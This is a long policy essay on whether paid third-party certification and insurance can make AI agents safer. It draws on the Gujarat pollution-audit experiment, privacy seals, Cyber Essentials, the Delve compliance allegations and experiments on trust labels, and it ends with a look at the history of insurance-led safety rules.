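Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade securities made from bundles of loans. Many securities with top grades later failed. Other things also went wrong, including a fall in house prices that few people expected, so these failures alone do not prove that the fees corrupted the ratings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two closer comparisons, which give better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, surveillance staff judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the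 other by investors. The grades differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues had stronger evidence because they ran an experiment. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

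The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

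The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left about half of them under the ordinary rules and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
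- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the ordinary rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors apparently preferred readings that passed without looking too good. Nearly three-quarters of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

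| Pollution readings of all kinds | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors reported a pass than the engineers found one | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors did not cause the difference.

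About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

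The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

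Because the researchers changed several things together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. False reports also continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

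A factory's emissions are easier to measure than an AI agent's reliability, and two honest testers could reach different results on the same agent. But the incentives are similar, and the experiment suggests two warning signs that buyers can look for: an audit fee too low to pay for the work, and a cluster of results that barely pass. Anyone could spot such a cluster if certifiers published scores.

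Reputation gives auditors some reason to be accurate. In separate work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, which would apply to AIUC as the sole issuer of its certificate. But rating agencies were also few and well known, and their reputations did not prevent lenient ratings.

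### Would insurers judge better?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 AI Frontiers essay also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applies this kind of objection to developers of the most capable models. Several proposed laws would have the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify developers against safety outcomes the state has chosen. The essay accepts that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that private experts can keep their standards up to date, but it objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisation that judges them. It would have the state require liability insurance instead, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments.

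*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit behind one of the model laws, stresses that under the IVO system the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are "three separate entities". That is an improvement on AIUC, which does two of these jobs itself. But Gujarat had the same separation between the plants, the private firms that tested them and the state, which set the limits. The state also certified the auditors and could strike them off. Auditors still filed false reports because the plants were their customers. A licensing law that lets developers choose and pay their verifiers would repeat this weakness unless the state checks the verifiers' work far more often than Gujarat did.

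Under mandatory insurance, the developer would still choose and pay the company that judges it, but a carrier would lose more from a mistake than a verifier does. Suppose the vendor with $150,000 of expected losses has $100,000 to spend. A verifier that passes it keeps the whole fee, less the cost of its work. A carrier that sells it a policy without an intermediary can expect to lose $50,000. An MGA on a 20% commission makes $20,000, so its incentives are closer to the verifier's than to the carrier's.

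The essay's argument therefore works when the company that assesses the risk also bears the loss. It weakens if an MGA assesses the risk for a distant carrier, or if the carrier has passed all of the risk to a reinsurer in return for a fee. A law that only required developers to be insured would allow both arrangements. The law could also require the assessor to bear a minimum share of each loss.

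Policy limits weaken the argument too. An insurer with a limit of $50 million loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million accident. It has good reason to prevent ordinary failures, such as a fault that makes a support agent leak customer data, but much less reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the worst cases. With the models the essay discusses, people worry most about those worst cases.

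An insurer that holds the risk can have a stronger incentive to reduce it than its customers do. A blog post by LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, but the owner gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer covering the whole neighbourhood benefits because it pays fewer claims. Similarly, an insurer covering hundreds of companies that use the same AI model would gain from a fix to that model, even if no single customer found it worth demanding.

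An insurer that bears losses does not necessarily investigate its customers. Cyber insurers had their own capital at stake but, according to CSIS, never developed ways to check what their customers told them. They could stay in business by charging everyone enough to cover the average loss. An insurer has a financial reason to investigate a customer only if what it learns is worth more than the investigation costs, and a cheap policy for a small vendor may never justify a week of testing.

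### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to separate advising from certifying. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, forbids certifiers to advise their clients on managing AI. AIUC's scheme falls outside that standard. According to Schellman, AIUC's team helps fix the gaps it finds before certification, which would be hard to reconcile with the ISO rule. AIUC could leave this work to consultants who have no part in the tests or the certificate, though the process would be slower. But under ISO/IEC 42006, companies still pay the bodies that certify them, so the main incentive to be lenient remains.

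Schellman promotes its independence by saying that it works "as an independent assessor only" and does no consulting. This addresses the worry that an auditor might go easy on a client to win consulting contracts, but an auditor might still go easy to get hired again the next year.

Outside accreditation means that another organisation checks the certifier. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC authorised Schellman to audit against AIUC-1. AIUC does examine its auditors. Sensiba, for example, has only provisional accreditation until it completes a witness audit, in which the accreditor observes the auditor at work. But no outsider observes AIUC's own testing. The AICPA, which has partnered with AIUC on a new certification since October 2026, could take that role if the partners agreed to it.

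However, accreditors mostly check whether an auditor is competent and follows procedure. The auditors in Gujarat were competent, since they could report accurately when somebody else paid them. Accreditation is more likely to catch a tester who doesn't know how to attack an AI agent than one who stops attacking too soon.

Assigning auditors to vendors would address the incentive to be lenient. AIUC already keeps a list of accredited firms, so it could pick one at random for each vendor and collect a fixed fee. AI products take longer to understand than smokestacks, so changing auditors every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs. Vendors might prefer a rival scheme that let them choose their auditor. Because AIUC-1 is voluntary, unlike Gujarat's audits, assignment would last only if large buyers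 insisted on it.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessing the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. Assessors paid from this fund would depend less on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry if the contributing companies decided who received the grants. The plan therefore needs an outsider to choose the assessors.

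Assigned auditors would not solve the problem of AIUC's own tests, because AIUC is the only tester, so back-checks would help more there. A second firm could retest a random fifth of certified agents each year, using attacks that AIUC had not chosen. If a tester had wrongly passed ten agents, the chance that at least one would be retested is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, but this means checking its own work. The second firm would need to answer to buyers or the carrier rather than to AIUC, and someone would have to decide beforehand how large a difference in results counts as a failure.

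AIUC could also take a fixed share of every loss. In the invented case, an MGA that took more than about 29% of the carrier's profit or loss on each policy would lose money by accepting the risky vendor. This would make the founders' reply true in the sense they intended. But it would require capital that a startup may prefer to spend on growth, and it would not affect the certification of uninsured agents.

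Publishing failure rates is easier because certified products already have entries in a public registry, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a sales-coaching tool. These entries could also give each product's failure rate by type of test. AIUC could add how many applicants it turned away and how many certificates it withdrew. A certifier that had never refused anyone would need to explain why, though weak applicants may drop out before they fail.

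Publishing failure rates helps only if they are accurate. Auditors in Gujarat reported exact pollution readings, not just a pass or a fail, and many of those readings were false. Published failure rates therefore need back-checks. The most useful figure would be how often insured agents with AIUC's certificate lead to claims, compared with similar insured agents without one. AIUC would find this harder to influence than failure rates, and a carrier that insures both kinds of agent could calculate it from its own records.

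## Do certificates predict better conduct, and do buyers read them correctly?

In the mid-2000s, websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. But British organisations with a government-backed cybersecurity certificate make far fewer insurance claims than those without one. Whether certified firms behave better therefore seems to depend on the certificate. Buyers can also misread certificates, either by trusting a worthless seal or by expecting too much of a good one.

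### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals that websites displayed on registration and checkout pages to reassure visitors. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, but later brought a case against TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the conduct of sites with and without the seals.

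The data on conduct came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman served. Its software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each form it found, and counted the messages that followed. It also used a separate virtual computer to install any programs the sites offered, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and excessive pop-ups. The sample was about half a million websites that were among the most popular according to a large American internet provider.

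| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor slightly more suspicious, even though almost 95% of the sites that had it were trustworthy.

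The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. He made this check because certified sites may tend to be more complex, which would give them more ways to fail an automated test. The difference also remained after he allowed for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

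Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, so dubious sites could get the seal easily. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there received 485 messages a week. TRUSTe also rarely punished members. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

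TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings after an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures are compatible with Edelman's. If 10 of every 100 applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe turned away 12, including five of those 10, the 88 certified sites would still include five untrustworthy ones, or 5.7%.

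A better defence of TRUSTe is that Edelman measured something the seal did not promise. TRUSTe's rules required sites to disclose how they used personal information, but did not restrict spyware or how many emails they sent. Edelman replies that users see a seal as a general sign of good business practice. Both points can be right, since TRUSTe may have enforced its narrow rules on many of these sites while their visitors expected much more.

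BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints against companies, and to have a satisfactory record there. Only three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been typical of other sites. The difference is not statistically significant, so the data are stronger evidence that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem than that its members were better than average.

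Strictness limited BBBOnLine's business. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. TRUSTe had more members, but the untrustworthy share rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% found in the sample of popular sites because it also includes members outside that sample. Edelman had no record of how sites had behaved in earlier years, so the earlier figures assume that their conduct had not changed.

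He suggests that TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and that later members benefited from the reputation those companies gave the seal. The same could happen with an AI certificate. If careful vendors apply first, a good early record will be weak evidence about the vendors that apply once customers demand the certificate.

The journal version of the study, Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011), found a similar pattern in search engines, where advertised sites tended to be less safe than the ordinary results. Users may nevertheless take a search engine's choice of advertisements as an implied endorsement.

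### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for basic technical protections against common online attacks. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Feryal Clark, a minister responsible for cybersecurity, cited the figure as proof that the scheme works. SC Magazine UK reports that she compared organisations with and without the certificate.

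Insurance claims are in one way better evidence than Edelman's automated tests, because they record actual losses. But the certified and uncertified groups may differ in ways unrelated to the certificate. The IT company Knowall explains in *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026) that certified businesses with a turnover below £20 million automatically get £25,000 of cyber liability cover. If the claims data include these policies, the certified group contains many small firms that might never have bought insurance otherwise, have few computers to attack, and may forget they are covered.

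In the invented example below, the certificate has no effect. Each year 0.5% of small firms and 10% of large firms make a claim, whether or not they are certified.

| | 1,000 certified firms | 1,000 uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 980 | 150 |
| Large firms | 20 | 850 |
| Expected claims | About 7 | About 86 |

Under these assumptions, the certified firms make 92% fewer claims only because more of them are small. The assumptions are extreme, and size alone probably does not explain all of the real difference. But size, industry and caution could together explain a large part of it.

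There are also reasons to think the certificate has a real effect. The scheme requires specific protections against common attacks, which should reduce the number that succeed. Some firms also get certified to bid for government contracts that require it, so certified firms were not necessarily the most careful to begin with. Clark added that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers, though these organisations may also be more careful in other ways.

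If careful firms are more likely to get certified, this selection helps buyers find them, even if certification did nothing to make them careful. Selection by size is less useful, because buyers can usually see how big a supplier is without a certificate.

An insurer could separate these explanations by comparing firms of the same size and industry, or the same firms before and after certification. The government could go further and pay to certify a random half of the firms that want it, then compare the insurance claims of the two halves. The UK government had awarded almost 190,000 certificates by the scheme's tenth anniversary, so a trial would have enough participants.

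### The allegations against Delve

A certificate provides no evidence about conduct if nobody does the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that automates the paperwork for security audits, of selling certificates based on little real auditing. Delve was valued at $300 million, according to Inc., and claimed more than 1,500 customers. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that some paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for several certifications, far less than established auditors charge.

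*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve faked compliance and lied when customers confronted it. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) summarises two main charges against the company: that it fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for information security, and that it sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

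The evidence includes a leaked spreadsheet with hundreds of customers' draft audit reports, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and had the same typo.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. AIChief reports that the company also offered all its customers free new tests and audits, though this does not amount to admitting that the original work was fake.

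A template could explain why the reports are alike, including a shared typo, which shows only that they have a common source. An honest auditor could describe every customer's password policy in the same words and still check each one. Identical test results, or a description of a computer system that the customer does not have, would be harder to explain this way. Similar wording alone cannot show whether the auditors did any testing, which is the central question.

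The startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. Neither event shows that the allegations are true.

LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to AI models from different companies. Delve handled its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. On March 24, 2026, days after the allegations appeared, two releases of the software carried malware that steals passwords and access keys. The releases were available for three hours, according to Zhu's *SOC 2 Won't Save You From Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), and developers download the software 3.4 million times a day.

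The two affairs involve the same certificate but have no known causal connection. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security-scanning tool in its software release process. A proper SOC 2 audit examines how a company manages its suppliers and might have revealed weak oversight of such tools. But an audit reviews past months, and even a good one can easily miss a three-hour attack through a trusted tool.

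In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM has since told customers in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new report is ready. These steps suggest that LiteLLM no longer wanted to rely on Delve's work, but they are not an admission that its earlier certificates were meaningless.

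The leaked reports covered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and two sets of privacy rules, the American HIPAA and the European GDPR, none of which certifies an AI system. LiteLLM sells AI software, but its certificates were about security.

Inc. lists Lovable, which later earned the AIUC-1 certificate, among the customers leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reports Lovable's statement that it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. AIUC-1 is a separate scheme, so the allegations against Delve are not evidence against AIUC-1.

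The affair suggests where an AI certificate would be vulnerable to the same kind of fraud. A vendor's compliance software could fabricate the documents behind some of the AIUC scheme's controls, but not the results of the attacks on each agent, because AIUC runs those itself.

### What a record of AI incidents could show

The evidence above comes from websites, British firms and compliance startups, so it is only a rough guide to AI agents. None of it compares certified agents with uncertified ones, and such a comparison would need many vendors.

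Suppose 5% of uncertified vendors have a serious incident each year and certification halves the risk to 2.5%. A researcher would need about 900 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference within a year. With only 50 certified vendors, there would be an 8% chance of a year without incidents even if the certificate had no effect, and a 28% chance if it halved the risk. So a year without incidents or a single leak at a certified vendor would be only weak evidence of whether the certificate works.

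Counting incidents can also be unfair to certified vendors. A vendor that keeps detailed logs, as a good standard might require, will discover mistakes that a careless competitor misses, so the competitor would appear safer. Certified vendors may also have more customers, and an agent that handles ten million conversations a year has more chances to fail than one that handles ten thousand.

A controlled test would avoid most of these problems. Independent testers could run the same new attacks on 100 certified and 100 uncertified agents that do similar work, then compare the failure rates. This would show whether a certificate helps a buyer choose, though not whether certification caused any difference.

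### Do AI labels make people more trusting?

Edelman thought that seals persisted partly because some users trusted them without good reason. He cited Baye and Morgan, who found that merchants on comparison-shopping websites could charge more without losing customers if they had seals. He also noted that a company can test a seal by showing it to a random half of its visitors, and that hundreds of firms kept renewing theirs.

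The evidence on AI labels comes mostly from experiments, and the results are mixed. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then saw the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label for digital services, were told that the AI had earned it, and rated both uses again.

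| Average rating | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The effects were small to medium, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, and may be overestimates. The same people rated the same AI twice with only a label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label.

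Later experiments that gave different groups different information found less of an effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some people got a human adviser. The others got an automated one with either no assurance, a certificate from TÜV (a German organisation well known for testing cars), or formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified.

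| Average | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Perceived dependability, from 1 to 7 | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The amounts varied so much from person to person that the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect on behaviour. The figures are compatible with people investing from about €5,000 less to €10,000 more with a certified adviser than with one without assurance.

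This certificate may have done so little because the description told people that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Vendors' announcements rarely include such a warning. If the warning made people more cautious, certifiers have an easy way to prevent overconfidence, but the experiment did not include a version without it, so we can't tell whether it had that effect.

The issuer may also matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award such a label, 49% of answers named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation. Only 5% named a company, and AIUC is a company.

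Another explanation is that labels work best on systems people trust moderately. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) uses this "trust tipping point" theory to reconcile the conflicting findings. The theory fits part of the Swiss survey, where trust rose more for high-stakes uses, which people had initially trusted less. But it does not easily explain the German result, since trust in the uncertified adviser was near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to rise.

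People also overstate how much labels affect them. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. But in their own experiment, certification had no detectable effect on how much people invested.

Most of these participants responded to descriptions of products they never used. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, those who thought it was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its performance mattered most, and the certificate no longer directly affected trust.

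Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, which lowered their trust. But the certificate also helped users of the unreliable system follow its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI sells AI consulting and its summary leaves out much of the method, so these results call for caution. They would be reassuring for a tool whose mistakes are obvious, but a customer using a refund chatbot may not discover a wrong answer until after paying for a flight.

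### Trust in things the label does not cover

A label can mislead people about what it covers even if it has little effect on average trust. Tausch and colleagues describe an early example from online shopping, Houston and Taylor's (1999) study of the WebTrust seal. The seal certified a site's business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of product quality.

The interviews by Scharowski et al. show that some of the Digital Trust Label's criteria are much easier to misread than others. The label's definition of "security" matched what 11 of the 12 interviewees had in mind, compared with nine for "data protection", eight for "reliability" and only two for "fair user interaction". Some interviewees noticed that the label did not report the AI's accuracy, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust". The survey's question about overall trust cannot show how many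 people misread the label.

Words alone can have a similar effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that called it either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Calling it "trustworthy" did not significantly change people's judgements about specific driving scenarios, but it made the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent, or well-intentioned. A certificate for safeguards and test results is not evidence of good intentions, so a vendor that calls its certified agent "trustworthy" may suggest more than the certificate supports.

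In the study by Tausch and colleagues, people who read that the adviser was formally verified were more confident that they understood it. They rated their knowledge of how it worked and its limits at 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for those who got no assurance. Some of the added confidence may be justified, since the description explained what the proof covered. But few people can check such a proof, and Wischnewski and colleagues found that verification was the kind of seal people understood least and wanted most.

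People also misread the absence of a label. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that rated their data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the rating, so people understood the scale. But they trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating.

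Grossman's theory of disclosure predicts that buyers will assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing, but Pfeuffer's participants did not, at least before they had seen the labels. A vendor with poor security would therefore do better to show no rating than a low one, and a voluntary scheme would mostly attract vendors that expect a good rating.

All these participants were members of the public, while the main buyers of certified agents are companies whose security teams can ask for the audit report. Professionals should make fewer mistakes, but many small businesses have no security team. Thinks Strategy and Insight's British study, *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, found that knowing an AI product was certified was enough for most people to trust it.

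### How people read "insured"

The experiments above tested certificates, seals, ratings and descriptions, but not the claim that an AI product is insured. This claim may be easier to misread, because "insured" doesn't specify who holds the policy or whom it pays. In writing about Lovable, the journalist Stan probably mistook a vendor's policy for its customers' own, and customers could make the same mistake.

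An experiment could measure how common the mistake is. Researchers could show one group an AI agent with no mention of insurance, a second group the same agent described as "insured", and a third group the agent with this description: "The vendor has insurance of up to $1 million for claims against it. The policy does not pay you directly." They could then describe a wrong answer that costs the customer $800 and ask who would pay. If the second group expected the insurer to compensate them and the third did not, the word "insured" would be misleading people. The researchers should also ask how likely the agent is to make mistakes, since people may assume that an insurer has tested it.

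## Can insurance replace regulation, as its promoters say?

AIUC's founders argue that insurance can do much of what people expect of regulation, a case they made in the July 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* and have repeated in interviews. Their argument rests largely on history, and they credit insurers with making houses, electrical goods and cars safer. Some of that history is right, but in most of these cases insurers worked alongside the law, and the founders themselves want the law to help with AI too.

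### What the founders propose

The essay argues that regulation moves too slowly and comes from officials without technical expertise, and that voluntary promises from AI developers lack force. Kvist told Goldman that companies were already walking their promises back. The founders present insurance, standards and audits as a third way to make AI safe, one that adapts faster than law and binds companies more tightly than a promise.

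Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that an insurer pays when an agent fails, so it wants a standard that prevents failures and an auditor who checks that vendors follow it. On this account, the insurer also has a reason not to demand too much, because vendors won't buy a policy with pointless conditions. Kvist argues more philosophically in Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* that regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law", citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that prices respond to change faster than officials can.

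Events have partly supported the complaint that regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. Six days before the deadline, according to CSIS, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, but the standard applies only to vendors that volunteer for it, while the Act will apply to every company within its scope. Private standard-setters write rules faster than legislators do, but they may be no faster at getting careless companies to follow them.

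In their essay, the founders also ask government for mandates and for backstops, which are public funds for losses too large for private insurers, and they expect safety measures that prove effective to become law. They have suggested that private markets cover at least the first $10 billion of a loss before a backstop begins. Kvist's model is American nuclear power, where the law requires operators to have insurance and caps their liability. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the law should make companies bear the risks they create, and criticised a Californian proposal for giving them too much protection from lawsuits.

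AIUC's later report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, goes further. It calls on governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, and it concedes that insurance "cannot replace law enforcement" when criminals misuse AI. Its 37 authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers, though not all of them endorse every claim.

"Replace" therefore overstates what the founders propose. They would have private bodies write and enforce most of the technical rules, while the state decides who is liable, requires some companies to carry insurance and pays for the worst disasters. Their shorter pieces can suggest otherwise. In Transformer, Trout, Dattani and Kvist wrote that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", and that insurance could do the same for AI.

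AIUC would gain from either version. It earns money from certificates and policies, so a mandate would require companies to buy something it sells, and a backstop would spare its insurance partners the largest losses. Some of the favorable coverage also comes from people with a stake in the company. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who thinks a private approach is more likely than regulation to get the details right, invested in AIUC's seed round, and Cosmos Institute discloses in its interview that Cosmos Ventures backs the company. These interests are a reason to check the history behind the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

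### Houses and electrical goods

The Friendly Society in Charleston, South Carolina, began insuring houses in the 1730s and failed after a great fire in 1740. Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752. The essay in Transformer calls the Contributionship America's first fire insurance mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own), but Upstarts Media's description of it as the "longest-tenured" is more accurate.

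The Contributionship is a real example of an insurer rewarding care, since it inspected houses and charged more for dangerous ones. But Philadelphia had fire laws long before it had fire insurance. From 1696 Pennsylvania fined people whose dirty chimneys caught fire and required householders to keep leather buckets. Franklin wanted more such laws. In a 1735 letter to his own newspaper, the source of "an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure", he proposed that the mayor license chimney sweeps and that the rules for bakehouses extend to the fireplaces of every house. London also required builders to use brick or stone after the Great Fire of 1666, more than a decade before anyone sold fire insurance there.

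Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a better example. Insurers backed its first tests of electrical equipment in 1894, when wiring was new and starting fires. They came to require its mark for coverage, and governments later wrote the mark into law, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. American fire codes developed similarly. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model codes. These have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, as CSIS explains, but insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces them.

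Insurers led in both cases, and the law then extended the rules to owners who had no insurance or didn't care about a discount. Unlike AIUC, UL doesn't sell insurance for the products it tests and certifies.

### Cars and road deaths

The insurance industry founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, which the essay in Transformer notes was nearly a decade before federal action. The essay credits the institute with developing crash ratings and lobbying for airbags, but the institute's own crash ratings came long after its founding.

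| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Insurers found the IIHS |
| 1966 | Congress authorises federal safety standards for vehicles |
| 1968 | The first standards for new cars take effect, including a requirement for seat belts |
| 1979 | The federal government begins publishing crash-test results for new cars |
| 1995 | The IIHS begins its own crash-test ratings |
| 1998 | Federal law requires airbags in all new cars from this model year |

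Federal crash results therefore came 16 years before the institute's ratings. In its first decade the IIHS mostly supported other organisations' road safety work. It became a serious research body after 1969, under William Haddon, who had just finished running the federal road safety agency. But insurers did some early work of their own. Liberty Mutual, for example, helped pay for a prototype safety car at Cornell in 1957. The institute's later tests have also been tougher than the government's in some respects, giving carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

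The history of airbags shows how much insurers valued regulation. In 1981 the federal government revoked a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that the government had not justified the decision. If discounts on premiums had been enough to get airbags into cars, State Farm would have had little need to sue.

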